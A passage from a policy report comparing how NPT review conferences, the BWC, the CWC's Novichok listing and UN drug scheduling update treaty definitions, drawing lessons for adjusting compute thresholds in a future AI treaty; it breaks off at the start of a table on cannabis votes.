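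The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. Four revisions shortened it from 13 pages to eight, largely because Viet removed passages that provoked objections. He dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons and another on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected. The revisions also removed calls for restraint in modernising arsenals and for a successor to New START, the expired US–Russian arms treaty. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

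The language on new technology also became weaker. The first draft had called for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks from emerging technologies. The last version referred only to discussing the technologies' risks and benefits. These cuts came even though preserving human control had attracted broad support, according to *The NPT after New York* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary by Emmanuelle Maitre. Delegations could similarly trade away an AI treaty's technical provisions late in a negotiation, even if most thought the provisions sensible.

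The final draft came out at midnight as the last day began, with only one paragraph still in brackets. That paragraph expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements and stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. If Viet had removed the sentence, the United States would probably have objected instead.

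Viet decided not to put the draft forward. The presidents of the 2015 and 2022 conferences, by contrast, had submitted their final texts, as Wan (2026) points out in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*. Viet told reporters that he had wanted to remain neutral. His decision spared both governments from having to object formally, but it also gave up the main pressure that consensus puts on a state that blocks agreement.

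The United States then tried to save seven paragraphs on improving the review process by moving them into a separate decision. Japan supported this, Russia opposed it, and China objected to adopting one part of a package on its own. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an opponent. The paragraphs had nothing to do with the war, but separating them from the rest of the text required the same consensus that the conference had just failed to reach.

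### Why an unrelated quarrel can block everything

Consensus is harder to reach in a large group. Diplomats from 130 states attended in 2026. As a rough illustration, if each state had an independent 1% chance of finding a text unacceptable, all 130 would accept it only about 27% of the time. Ten states would all accept it about 90% of the time. Real objections are not independent, and diplomats can talk one another out of many of them, but each extra party and each extra topic adds another possible source of objection.

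The package makes this worse, because a government that cares intensely about one paragraph can hold up all the others, including those it supports, and gain leverage by doing so. The NPT is also a natural place to raise wars and regional disputes, since many of them involve nuclear facilities or accusations of cheating. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue deadlocked all three recent conferences, and argues that they should not focus on such issues. Chatham House likewise says that review conferences cannot be the main forum for judging active crises. This is good advice, but a state that wants a crisis on the agenda has no reason to follow it.

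Regional disputes may also get too much of the blame. Wan argues that the dispute over Iran obscured the weaknesses of the draft itself, and Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared much whether the draft passed. Chatham House thinks that some other disagreement might have ended the conference if the one over Iran had not. High tension does not rule out agreement if the major powers both want the treaty to succeed. Chatham House points out that in 1985, with nuclear arsenals near their Cold War peak, the United States and the Soviet Union set their differences aside and helped the review conference reach consensus.

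An AI treaty with a few parties would avoid some of these difficulties, but probably not the hardest one, which is that a major power can block agreement. The United States did so in 2015 and Russia in 2022, and a treaty on advanced AI could do little without the United States or China. A quarrel between the two over Taiwan or trade could hold up a new compute threshold as easily as the war in Iran held up reporting rules. Drafters could reduce the risk by making the threshold a separate decision with its own voting rule from the start, since the parties are unlikely to agree to separate it once a dispute has begun.

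### Agreeing that a ban covers new biology

The BWC's conferences have done better at keeping a definition up to date. Article I uses a general-purpose criterion, prohibiting biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The conferences have spelled out what the criterion means as biology has changed.

In 2011 the parties to the biological weapons treaty declared that Article I covers "all naturally or artificially created or altered" biological agents and toxins, along with their components, whatever their origin or method of production. They also reaffirmed that the article applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, including those outside the life sciences. The declaration made it hard to argue that the treaty, written in the early 1970s, did not cover a virus assembled in a laboratory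 or a fragment of one.

In August 2026 the chair of a BWC working group drew delegates' attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The convention already covers those viruses without amendment. A government that made them in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification would break Article I, just as it would with anthrax.

The parties have also used an agreed understanding where an amendment made no progress. Article I does not expressly mention the *use* of biological weapons. At the 2006 conference, Iran proposed adding a ban on use to the article and to the convention's title. Five years later, the parties only recalled the proposal in their final document, but they also reaffirmed there that using biological agents for purposes that are not peaceful "is effectively a violation of Article I". They had closed most of the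 gap without needing any parliament to ratify an amendment.

This approach suits a general-purpose criterion because new technology does not alter the test. Governments only have to confirm that the existing rule covers a new technique. Agreement is also fairly easy, because no government wants to argue publicly for a right to make novel pathogens as weapons, and a broad reading of the ban does not burden one particular country or company.

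The 2022 BWC conference showed that failing to agree also does little harm. BWC final documents had normally included an article-by-article review of the convention, in which the parties restate such understandings. On the last day the president asked whether delegates agreed on that part, and the room fell silent, according to CBW Events, a specialist reporting service. He later announced that he had dropped it for lack of consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). The parties therefore did not renew their understandings that year, but the ban covered the same weapons as before.

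### Could this work for a number?

Although a conference could not reinterpret a fixed threshold, drafters could put a general standard in the treaty and leave the number to the conferences. The treaty might cover any AI system "capable of giving a novice substantial help in making a weapon of mass destruction", and the parties might record their understanding that this currently includes all models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. As methods improved, they could agree on a lower figure without amending the treaty.

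This is legally plausible but politically difficult. If the number were lowered, companies just above the new line would need permission for work they had previously been free to do, and their governments would know which companies those were. The BWC's understandings have rarely forced governments to decide whether to restrict particular companies. A failed conference would also do more damage than under the BWC, because the old figure would remain the only agreed guide while becoming less accurate every month. States could still say that the general standard covered models below the figure, but developers and courts would reasonably ask which ones.

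Consensus documents are also sometimes imprecise about numbers. In 2011 the BWC's parties encouraged one another to report on scientific cooperation "at least biannually", and they repeated the phrase in 2016. "Biannually" can mean twice a year or once every two years. Delegates were still sorting out the ambiguity in August 2026, when they found that the other five official language versions all specified every two years. The mistake did little harm in a voluntary reporting request, but a similar one in an AI treaty's rule for counting training compute could change which companies the treaty covered.

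The BWC's reporting forms use a more promising technique. Governments are asked to list their high-security laboratories each year, and the forms define those laboratories by the "latest edition" of a World Health Organization (WHO) biosafety manual or by equivalent guidelines. When the WHO publishes a new edition, the definition changes without any decision by the BWC's parties. An AI treaty could refer in the same way to the latest edition of a technical standard for measuring compute. The definition could then be updated faster, but whoever wrote the standard would control it, and a revision made for other reasons could accidentally change what the treaty covers. Governments accepted this arrangement for reports intended to build confidence, but they would probably be more reluctant to accept it for a rule that decides who needs a licence.

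### The attempt to give the BWC a scientific body

The BWC has always required its reviews to consider new science, but it has never had a permanent body to assess that science. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) explains that the parties have relied on occasional expert panels and on papers from national delegations. Between the 2016 and 2022 conferences, only twelve states and one bloc of countries submitted papers on science and technology or on scientific advice. Countries with few scientists working on these questions had little independent help.

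In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention decided to develop a mechanism to assess relevant science and advise them on it. They left the details to a working group, whose *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the condition that the group must first make "appropriate recommendations". The plan combines a large Review Group, open to experts from every party, with a smaller Reporting Committee that would turn the Review Group's work into reports. Temporary groups could study particular topics. Each review conference would have to renew the mandate.

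Speakers at an August 2026 event that UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, helped to organise agreed that this mechanism should be "strictly advisory" and feed into the existing reviews. Nobody proposes to let it change the convention, but its design has still taken years of negotiation. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) and *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) cover the main disagreements at this year's February and August sessions.

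| Question | Options under discussion | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Reporting Committee | A small committee beside the open group | Up to 25 members |
| Timing of reports | Every year, or only for the five-yearly conference | Annual reports, plus a five-year compilation for the conference |
| Replacing a member who leaves | The member's government chooses, or the mechanism's chair does | The parties decide at an informal meeting |
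| Balance of regions and sexes | Include a commitment, or leave it out | The United States alone held out against a compromise on 18 August |
| Role of consensus in the new bodies | Disputed | The working group's chair set the question aside |

If governments could simply send someone else to replace a member, the experts would start to look less independent and more like national representatives. Delegates also disagreed about whether reports should contain recommendations or only summarise the discussion, including differing views. A summary is easier to agree on but gives governments less to act on. Timing was another problem, because the mechanism's chair would have to compile a list of committee members before the review conference, but only that conference could create the mechanism and the post of chair.

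The larger obstacle is again that the panel of scientists is part of a package. The working group is negotiating it in the same draft as a second mechanism to promote scientific cooperation, which matters especially to developing countries, and text on verification and economic sanctions. The parties have disagreed for decades about whether importing countries should be able to challenge refusals of export licences. Iran and Russia have objected to the draft in recent sessions, and the United States has opposed letting a cooperation fund accept money from outside the convention's membership. Any of these disputes could block the panel, which most parties want.

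By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, but agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. The group has worked on substance for 55 working days and has five left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. On 5 December the outcome was still open. The parties will set the dates of the 2027 review conference at a meeting that begins on 14 December.

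If the report passes, the 2027 conference could create the mechanism five years after the parties decided to develop it. The working group's chair has suggested drafting measures so that the 2027 conference can put them into effect immediately, warning that some might otherwise have to wait until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Five years is therefore an optimistic estimate for adding an advisory panel with no power over the treaty's wording. Drafters who want a standing technical body for AI should establish it in the original treaty, because adding one later requires the same agreement that slows updates.

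### The case for meeting anyway

Review conferences still have defenders. Maitre argues that they should not be judged by whether they produce a final document. In 2026 most states submitted papers and negotiated until the last day, and many states without nuclear weapons were ready to accept a text that neglected their priorities. The treaty has kept operating through all three failures, and the IAEA's nuclear inspections do not depend on a review document. On this view, the conferences are valuable because they give every party, including those with no nuclear industry, a regular chance to question the powerful ones.

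When the United States tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests from the 2026 draft, the large majority that favoured the treaty kept that support in. A technical committee could not easily have applied that much political pressure. Governments may also be more willing to obey a rule they helped to shape, which matters when the rule restricts an industry as valuable as AI.

Elbahtimy calls the claim that agreed documents are unnecessary "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes partly from its political authority, which repeated failure weakens. Attendance supports his concern. Maitre reports that delegations in 2026 were smaller and less senior than usual, and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. Universal membership also does not guarantee equal influence. When the BWC working group split into parallel meetings in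 August, some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all.

These arguments are strongest for political questions, such as whether an AI treaty's threshold should cover every model with a dangerous ability or only the few most advanced ones. All the parties have a legitimate interest in that choice, and it should not need revisiting every few months. They have much less reason to negotiate each new threshold figure themselves. Some draft AI treaties would hold reviews every three years instead of five, but this would not help much if one government could still block the result.

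## The Chemical Weapons Convention: changing a list of controlled chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has five-yearly review conferences. The one in 2023 was the second in a row to end without consensus on a final document, according to PRIF (2023), a German peace research institute. Between those two conferences, in November 2019, the parties still added a group of nerve agents to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals. The convention has a separate procedure for changing its lists, so the change bound all 193 parties without any parliament having to ratify it. In this case, the procedure took 600 days from formal proposal to legal effect.

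### What the lists are for

The convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended use, whether or not they are listed, so its lists, called schedules, affect only what governments must declare and what inspectors check. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no known uses except as chemical warfare agents or ingredients for them. Schedules 2 and 3 are for chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses, and those in Schedule 3 are in wide commercial use.

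Schedule 1 carries the heaviest duties. A government with a small production plant for a Schedule 1 chemical must send the OPCW's secretariat a description of the plant and its location. It must also report other sites that hold the chemical for protective, medical or research purposes, and declare each year what it plans to do there. OPCW inspectors then visit the sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

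NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's national authority for the convention, notes that verification also covers plants making unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a broad residual category. A low reporting threshold in an AI treaty would similarly give inspectors some information about developers that an outdated main threshold had missed.

### The procedure in Article XV

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the treaty. For a formal amendment, a majority of all the parties must vote in favour at a special conference, with none voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

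All changes to the schedules take the second, simplified route. This rule avoids disputes over whether adding a chemical is a technical matter. Provisions in the other annexes can be changed by the simplified route only if the change is administrative or technical. The detailed rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another, cannot be changed this way at all. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise list the numbers that can be changed by a simplified route and exclude inspectors' powers from it.

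Under the simplified route, a party sends a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW's secretariat, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The recommendation then becomes final unless a party objects within 90 days.

If even one state objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members. Under Article VIII, the Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, so one state can delay a change but not veto it. Parties cannot opt out of an approved change. It takes effect for all of them 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period.

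Parties can also object when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, so a government with little support in the Council can still take it to the full membership.

### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

The parties first changed the schedules because of an attempted murder. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The UK accused Russia, which denied involvement. In June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

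The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records most of the dates of the steps that followed, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the last two.

| Step | Time limit in Article XV | Date | Days since previous step |
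|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | – | 4 March 2018 | – |
| Three-state proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 226 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt of proposal | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Council recommends adoption | 90 days from receipt of proposal | 14 January 2019 | 31 |
| Russia objects | 90 days from receipt of recommendation | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Conference adopts the change | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
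| Director-General notifies parties | None | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Entry into force | 180 days from notification | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The change took effect 826 days after the attack, or about two years and three months. The Director-General's evaluation accounted for only 59 of those days, so a faster evaluation would have saved little time. Most of the time was spent waiting for a government to make a formal proposal, for the annual Conference to meet, and for the change to take effect. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect about 360 days after the proposal. A Conference able to vote within a month of an objection would have saved about 200 days.

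A compute threshold could become outdated in 600 days. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a threshold that was right when a government proposed it would be about six times too high when it took effect. If the compute fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be about 19 times too high. Even on the uncontested 360-day route, it would be about three times too high in the first case and six times too high in the second.

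Waiting periods also give the parties time to prepare. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that governments did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, when the new listing took effect, Russia did not have to declare the site. Under an AI treaty, a developer could hurry to finish a large training run before a lower threshold took effect. Drafters could prevent this by applying the new threshold to any run still in progress on the day the parties adopt it.

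### Why nobody acted for two decades

The schedules had not changed since the convention entered into force in April 1997, although Western governments knew about the Soviet Novichok programme by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz say that these governments kept the agents out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, later published chemical structures in a book.

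The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered Novichok nerve agents in 2011. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, reports that the published accounts disagreed about the agents' structures and that nobody outside the secret programmes could check them. The scientists who were supposed to follow new developments therefore lacked reliable data, and the governments with better information had reasons to keep it secret.

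The Board has little formal power. It advises the Director-General on new science and on governments' proposed changes to the schedules, but neither the Board nor the Director-General can propose a change. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Director-General appoints the Board's 25 members from governments' nominees. They serve as independent experts for three-year terms and must disclose anything that might affect their impartiality. They may come from the chemical industry or defence organisations as well as universities.

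This limit caused some confusion in 2018. In April, Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to use of the simplified procedure, and Russia itself urged the Director-General to draft a change to the schedules. Kelle writes that governments calling for the secretariat to act did not fully appreciate that one of them had to make a formal request. The Director-General asked the Board for advice on 2 May. Its report of 3 July recommended considering whether new nerve agents belonged in the schedules. The three governments submitted their proposal 105 days later.

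A right to propose changes might have saved those 105 days, but it probably would not have put Novichoks on the list in 2011, because the Board lacked verifiable evidence. A technical body for AI could have the same problem. A company or an intelligence agency might discover a training method that makes small runs dangerous, and have good reasons not to publish it. Explaining why the threshold had to fall could help other developers find the method. The body would need confidential access to unpublished research, and governments would have to take some of its advice on trust, as they would with secret capability tests.

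### A bargain over two lists

Russia submitted its own proposal on 30 November 2018. Two of its five parts covered a few of the Novichoks in the joint proposal, and a third added another Novichok. The fourth covered carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth covered chemicals that some publications had described as alternative Novichok structures.

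The Director-General's evaluation found that the fifth group did not fit the convention's guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia refused to remove it, according to a Canadian diplomat cited in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019). The Council rejected all five parts on 25 February 2019. Six weeks earlier, the Council had approved the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block it.

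On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal, so both went to the Conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. The Conference then adopted the joint proposal and the rest of Russia's by consensus, with one stroke of the gavel. Kimball reports in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its list.

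This was a political bargain, though the experts' findings limited the terms the parties could negotiate. Russia had to give up the group of chemicals that failed the evaluation. But governments shaped the result by choosing which chemicals to propose and how broadly to define them. The joint proposal defined whole families of molecules, while the third part of Russia's proposal named a single compound, which became its own Schedule 1 entry.

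In April 2020, before the change took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this narrow entry left a loophole. They recommended listing the compound's whole family, along with a related family of Novichoks that both proposals had missed. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Arms Control Today, 2020) reported that the OPCW found the agent similar to scheduled chemicals but not among the new entries. According to Kelle, it combined features of one of the new families and of Russia's single compound. That description fits the related family that Costanzi and Koblentz wanted to add. A body of chemists free to draft the entries might well have included that family.

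This kind of bargain would be harder to strike over a compute threshold. In 2019 the parties could satisfy both sides by making the list longer, because adding carbamates did not weaken the controls on Novichoks. If one government wants a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and another wants 10²⁵, they cannot adopt both for the same duty. They could split the difference, or one could accept the other's number in exchange for concessions on counting rules or inspections, but the threshold would then reflect bargaining strength as well as evidence of danger.

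### The limits of any list

Kelle considers the schedules useful for verification but argues that no list, however long, will ever be complete. Defining families of chemicals helps fill the gaps. One family in the joint proposal covers about 3 × 10¹¹ possible structures (880 × 880 × 386,760), counting only molecules with simple or branched carbon chains, while the corresponding parts of Russia's proposal covered seven. A slightly altered molecule is much less likely to fall outside the broader definition, but Russia objected that such a definition could include substances of fairly low toxicity. Kelle adds that officials without training in chemistry may be unable to tell whether a substance belongs to a listed family.

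A more recent case involved a poison other than a Novichok. Navalny died in a Siberian prison in February 2024. Two years later the UK formally told the OPCW that the Russian state had used epibatidine, a toxin from a poison dart frog, on him, according to The Insider's *UK accuses Moscow of “blatant breach” of Chemical Weapons Convention*. Schedule 1 names only two natural toxins, saxitoxin and ricin, but the UK could still accuse Russia of breaking the convention because the general ban also covers unlisted poisons. An AI treaty that defined covered systems only by a compute threshold would have no such fallback, so a dangerous model trained just below the threshold would be legal until the parties changed the number.

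Kelle wanted the parties to use the 2023 review conference to reaffirm and clarify that the general ban covers more than warfare between states, but the conference adopted no final document in which they could do so. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reported that Russia and Syria blocked the draft because it mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons. Some governments had been interested in adopting the document by vote. Before the outcome was known, CBW Events (2023) noted that annual sessions of the Conference had voted on substantive matters, but that review conferences had always worked by consensus.

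No government appears to have formally proposed another change to the schedules since the Novichok listing, despite known gaps, although the Scientific Advisory Board's 2022 agenda included a talk on expanding them (OPCW, 2022). In November 2026 Russia again failed to regain a seat on the Executive Council, according to Life.ru's *Исполнительный совет ОЗХО вновь сформировали без участия России* (2026). It would therefore have no vote there on a new listing, but it could still object within 90 days and send the proposal to the Conference.

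## Drug scheduling: WHO experts recommend, governments vote

The UN drug conventions settle disagreements about their lists by vote, so a single government cannot delay a new listing by objecting to it, as Russia did with the Novichoks. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts, who assess a substance and recommend whether to control it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's main drug policy body, then votes. Its 53 member states decide for all the parties, most of which have no seat. In 2026 this procedure brought two new synthetic opioids under control about seven months after the experts' review. It has also led to long arguments over cannabis, ketamine and coca about how much power the experts should have.

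### From notification to vote

Two treaties contain the lists. The *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* covers drugs such as opioids, cocaine and cannabis, and the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* covers others such as hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives. Each treaty has four schedules, which carry different duties for governments. A party that wants to add, move or remove a substance notifies the UN Secretary-General, who passes the request to WHO, the Commission and the other parties. WHO can also start the process itself, which the OPCW's scientific advisers cannot do.

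WHO gives the review to its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence. According to CND Blog's *48th WHO ECDD Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2025), the committee uses data on medical and non-medical use, poisonings, seizures and existing controls. It does preliminary reviews and fuller "critical" reviews, and a critical review can lead it to recommend scheduling the substance. The committee meets in private, but outsiders can submit written statements or ask to speak at an online information session beforehand, according to WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026).

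Under the 1961 convention, the experts ask whether a substance is open to abuse and ill effects similar to those of drugs already on the lists, or is convertible into one of them. Under the 1971 convention, the substance must either cause dependence and act on the central nervous system in specified ways, or resemble a listed substance in its abuse and ill effects. The 1971 convention also requires WHO to have enough evidence that abuse is causing, or is likely to cause, a public health and social problem that warrants international control.

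The conventions also differ in how a decision takes effect. The chair of the Commission stated the two voting rules before the March 2026 votes, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026).

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | More than half of the members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members (36 of 53) |
| When a decision binds | When a party receives notice of it | 180 days after the notice |
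| Opt-out | None | Limited, and mainly for newly added substances |
| Control before the review ends | The Commission can order it | Each party must only consider it |
| Appeal to the UN Economic and Social Council | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |

Because the two-thirds rule counts every member, an absence or an abstention under the 1971 convention has the same effect as a vote against.

A party that opts out under the 1971 convention must give written notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, and explain why. It must still license manufacturers and traders, respect certain limits on exports and imports, and punish violations. If its refusal seriously endangers the convention's aims, the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance, can ask for an explanation and eventually recommend that other parties stop trading particular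 substances with that country. This is much safer than a complete exemption. In an AI treaty, a state that rejected a lower compute threshold might still have to report every training run above that threshold.

Any party can appeal a scheduling decision to the Economic and Social Council, a political body that may confirm, alter or reverse it. The decision stays in force during the appeal, whereas an objection under the Chemical Weapons Convention suspends the change until the full membership votes.

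Provisional control lets governments act before they have all the evidence, and some draft AI treaties include emergency powers for a similar reason. Once a substance has been notified under the 1961 convention, the Commission can require every party to apply Schedule I controls until it makes its final decision. Article 3 sets no time limit on these controls. But the Commission has to meet and vote to use this power, and it usually makes scheduling decisions once a year.

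### Seven months for a new opioid

The expert committee reviewed three new drugs on 20–22 October 2025 and recommended controlling all of them. Two were nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids often stronger than fentanyl. *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), from the UN drugs office (UNODC), gives the dates the controls took effect.

| Substance | First reported | Vote in March 2026 (for–against–abstaining) | Control in force | Days after review |
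|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazepyne (nitazene) | 2023 | 48–0–1 | 29 May 2026 | 219 |
| N-desethyl etonitazene (nitazene) | 2021 | 49–0–0 | 29 May 2026 | 219 |
| MDMB-FUBINACA (synthetic cannabinoid) | 2015 | 49–0–0 | 25 November 2026 | 399 |

Even the slower drug procedure compares well with the Novichok listing, which took 600 days from proposal to legal effect. The drug procedure could easily have been faster, because the Secretary-General sent out the decisions about 11 weeks after the session ended, while the head of the OPCW took 13 days to do the same task. If the Secretary-General had been as quick, the nitazene controls would have applied about five months after the review.

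If the required compute fell threefold a year, a compute threshold that was right at the time of a review would be about twice as high as it should be 219 days later. If the required compute fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be about three times as high as it should be. That is tolerable, but the time before the review also counts, and it was much longer for these drugs. Isotonitazepyne had reached 11 countries by the time its listing took effect.

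Some of that earlier delay was reasonable, since a drug that hardly anyone takes does not need a worldwide ban. Detections of MDMB-FUBINACA rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and a WHO official told the Commission that the increase was linked to a simpler, one-step production method that uses readily available chemicals. The same molecule had become easier to make, much as algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a dangerous model.

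According to the Global Commission on Drug Policy's *Global Commission Engages at CND69 Amid Evolving Dynamics in International Drug Policy* (2026), every resolution at the March session had to go to a vote because the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' tradition of consensus had broken down. Yet nobody voted against any of the three listings. Each listing was a separate decision with its own voting rule, so disputes over the resolutions could not block it. By contrast, the dispute over Iran at the nuclear review conference two months later blocked the whole final document.

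### Listing variants one at a time

A chemist can often alter a controlled molecule slightly and get an unlisted one with similar effects. In March 2025 the Commission's new listings included another nitazene, N-desethyl isotonitazene, along with the cannabinoid HHC and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol (UNODC, 2025). Two more nitazenes followed in March 2026. By October the expert committee's agenda included yet another, etomethazene, and two opioids from a newer family, the orphines, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026).

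Sellers can put a new molecule on the market as soon as they can make it, while the experts need laboratory studies, seizures or poisonings before they can recommend controlling it. By the time the Commission voted on N-desethyl etonitazene, at least three deaths had confirmed links to it. According to a speaker whose statement CND Blog reported, the Commission had placed 89 new psychoactive substances under control on WHO's advice, while the UN was monitoring 168 new synthetic opioids alone. The speaker added that scheduling had helped slow the rise in new substances, so listing them one at a time seems to do some good, even if it never catches up with the number on the market.

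The alternative is to control a whole family at once, as China told the Commission in March 2026 it already did for nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids. A family listing would have covered the later nitazenes without another review, so sellers would have gained little from small chemical changes. But it would not have covered the orphines, and it might well have pushed sellers towards them sooner.

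Chemical families can also include useful medicines. Etomidate, an anaesthetic, was up for preliminary review in October 2026 after the UN warned that it and its chemical relatives were being detected more often. A family listing that covered etomidate would need exceptions for hospitals. The conventions also make group listing awkward, because WHO's findings concern a particular substance and its abuse, and a molecule nobody has taken has no record of abuse. The 1971 convention does allow WHO to act on *likely* abuse. But when Spain proposed several additions in 1997, WHO advised against controlling some of them as a group, and there is no record that the Commission acted on those.

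A compute threshold already works like a family listing, since it covers every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and officials don't have to show that each one is dangerous. Both can be avoided by moving just outside the definition. Developers who use distillation or heavy run-time computing to get strong results from a small training run are doing roughly what drug makers do when they switch from nitazenes to orphines.

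### How far WHO's findings bind the Commission

Under Article 2 of the 1971 convention, WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", so the Commission cannot substitute its own view of whether a drug causes dependence or how useful it is in medicine. The Commission must also take into account the economic, social, legal, administrative and other factors it considers relevant. It can clearly reject a WHO recommendation to list a drug, and has done so several times, but whether it can list a drug against WHO's advice is disputed.

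In March 2014, China asked for ketamine to be placed in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, the strictest category. Citing the International Narcotics Control Board, it called ketamine the most widely abused uncontrolled substance in Asia, according to IDPC's *Against WHO advice, China pushing for ketamine scheduling* (2015). Ketamine is also an essential anaesthetic, particularly where hospitals lack the equipment to give anaesthetic gases. The expert committee reviewed the drug that June, and in November WHO advised against any international control.

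Some governments thought that this advice ended the matter, and the Commission's secretariat asked the UN's lawyers whether it did. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) reproduces their reply, which was that the Commission could still list ketamine if it first considered all the relevant factors. The lawyers reasoned that only the Commission has the power to add a substance, and that it would fail in its duty if it looked at the medical evidence alone. They also stressed that their view was not definitive.

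The official commentary on the convention, published in 1976, suggests the opposite. It says that if WHO finds that a substance lacks the dangerous properties in the convention, the Commission "would not be authorized to place it under control". The lawyers cited no case in which the Commission had added a drug against WHO's advice. Ketamine does not fit the commentary's example perfectly, however, because people do abuse it. WHO objected at least partly because of the danger to patients who would lose access to anaesthesia. Governments might see access as a social question for them to weigh, although the convention makes a drug's medical usefulness part of WHO's assessment.

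In *The ketamine controversy, continued*, Jelsma (2015) called the lawyers' reasoning "questionable" and warned that a vote to list ketamine would set a precedent for bypassing expert advice. The O'Neill Institute's *Scheduling ketamine under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971* agreed with the lawyers, because a WHO veto would let an international organisation's recommendation override the votes of the treaty's parties. The paper still opposed listing ketamine, arguing that the social and economic factors also weighed against it.

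China reduced its request to Schedule IV, the lightest category, and in March 2015 the Commission postponed the decision. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *WHO recommends not restricting ketamine* reports that WHO then repeated its advice. The Commission therefore did not have to settle the legal question. Governments that want new controls still appeal to WHO. In March 2026 Kenya asked it to evaluate tramadol, a cheap opioid, and to keep ketamine under discussion. Nigeria, which blames traffickers for flooding West Africa with high-dose tramadol, also called for a listing based on WHO's assessment.

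Separating findings from decisions is still a good idea for an AI treaty. A technical body could determine how much compute a dangerous ability now requires, and governments could decide which duties apply at that level. The drafters would need to state whether governments may set a stricter threshold than the body recommends, because the drug treaty's use of the word "determinative" has left that question open for half a century.

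### Cannabis: one recommendation out of eight

In January 2019 WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances. The Commission postponed the vote twice, asking for more time to understand the consequences. It voted on 2 December 2020. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) gives the results.

| Recommendation (all under the 1961 convention) | For–against–abstaining | Result |
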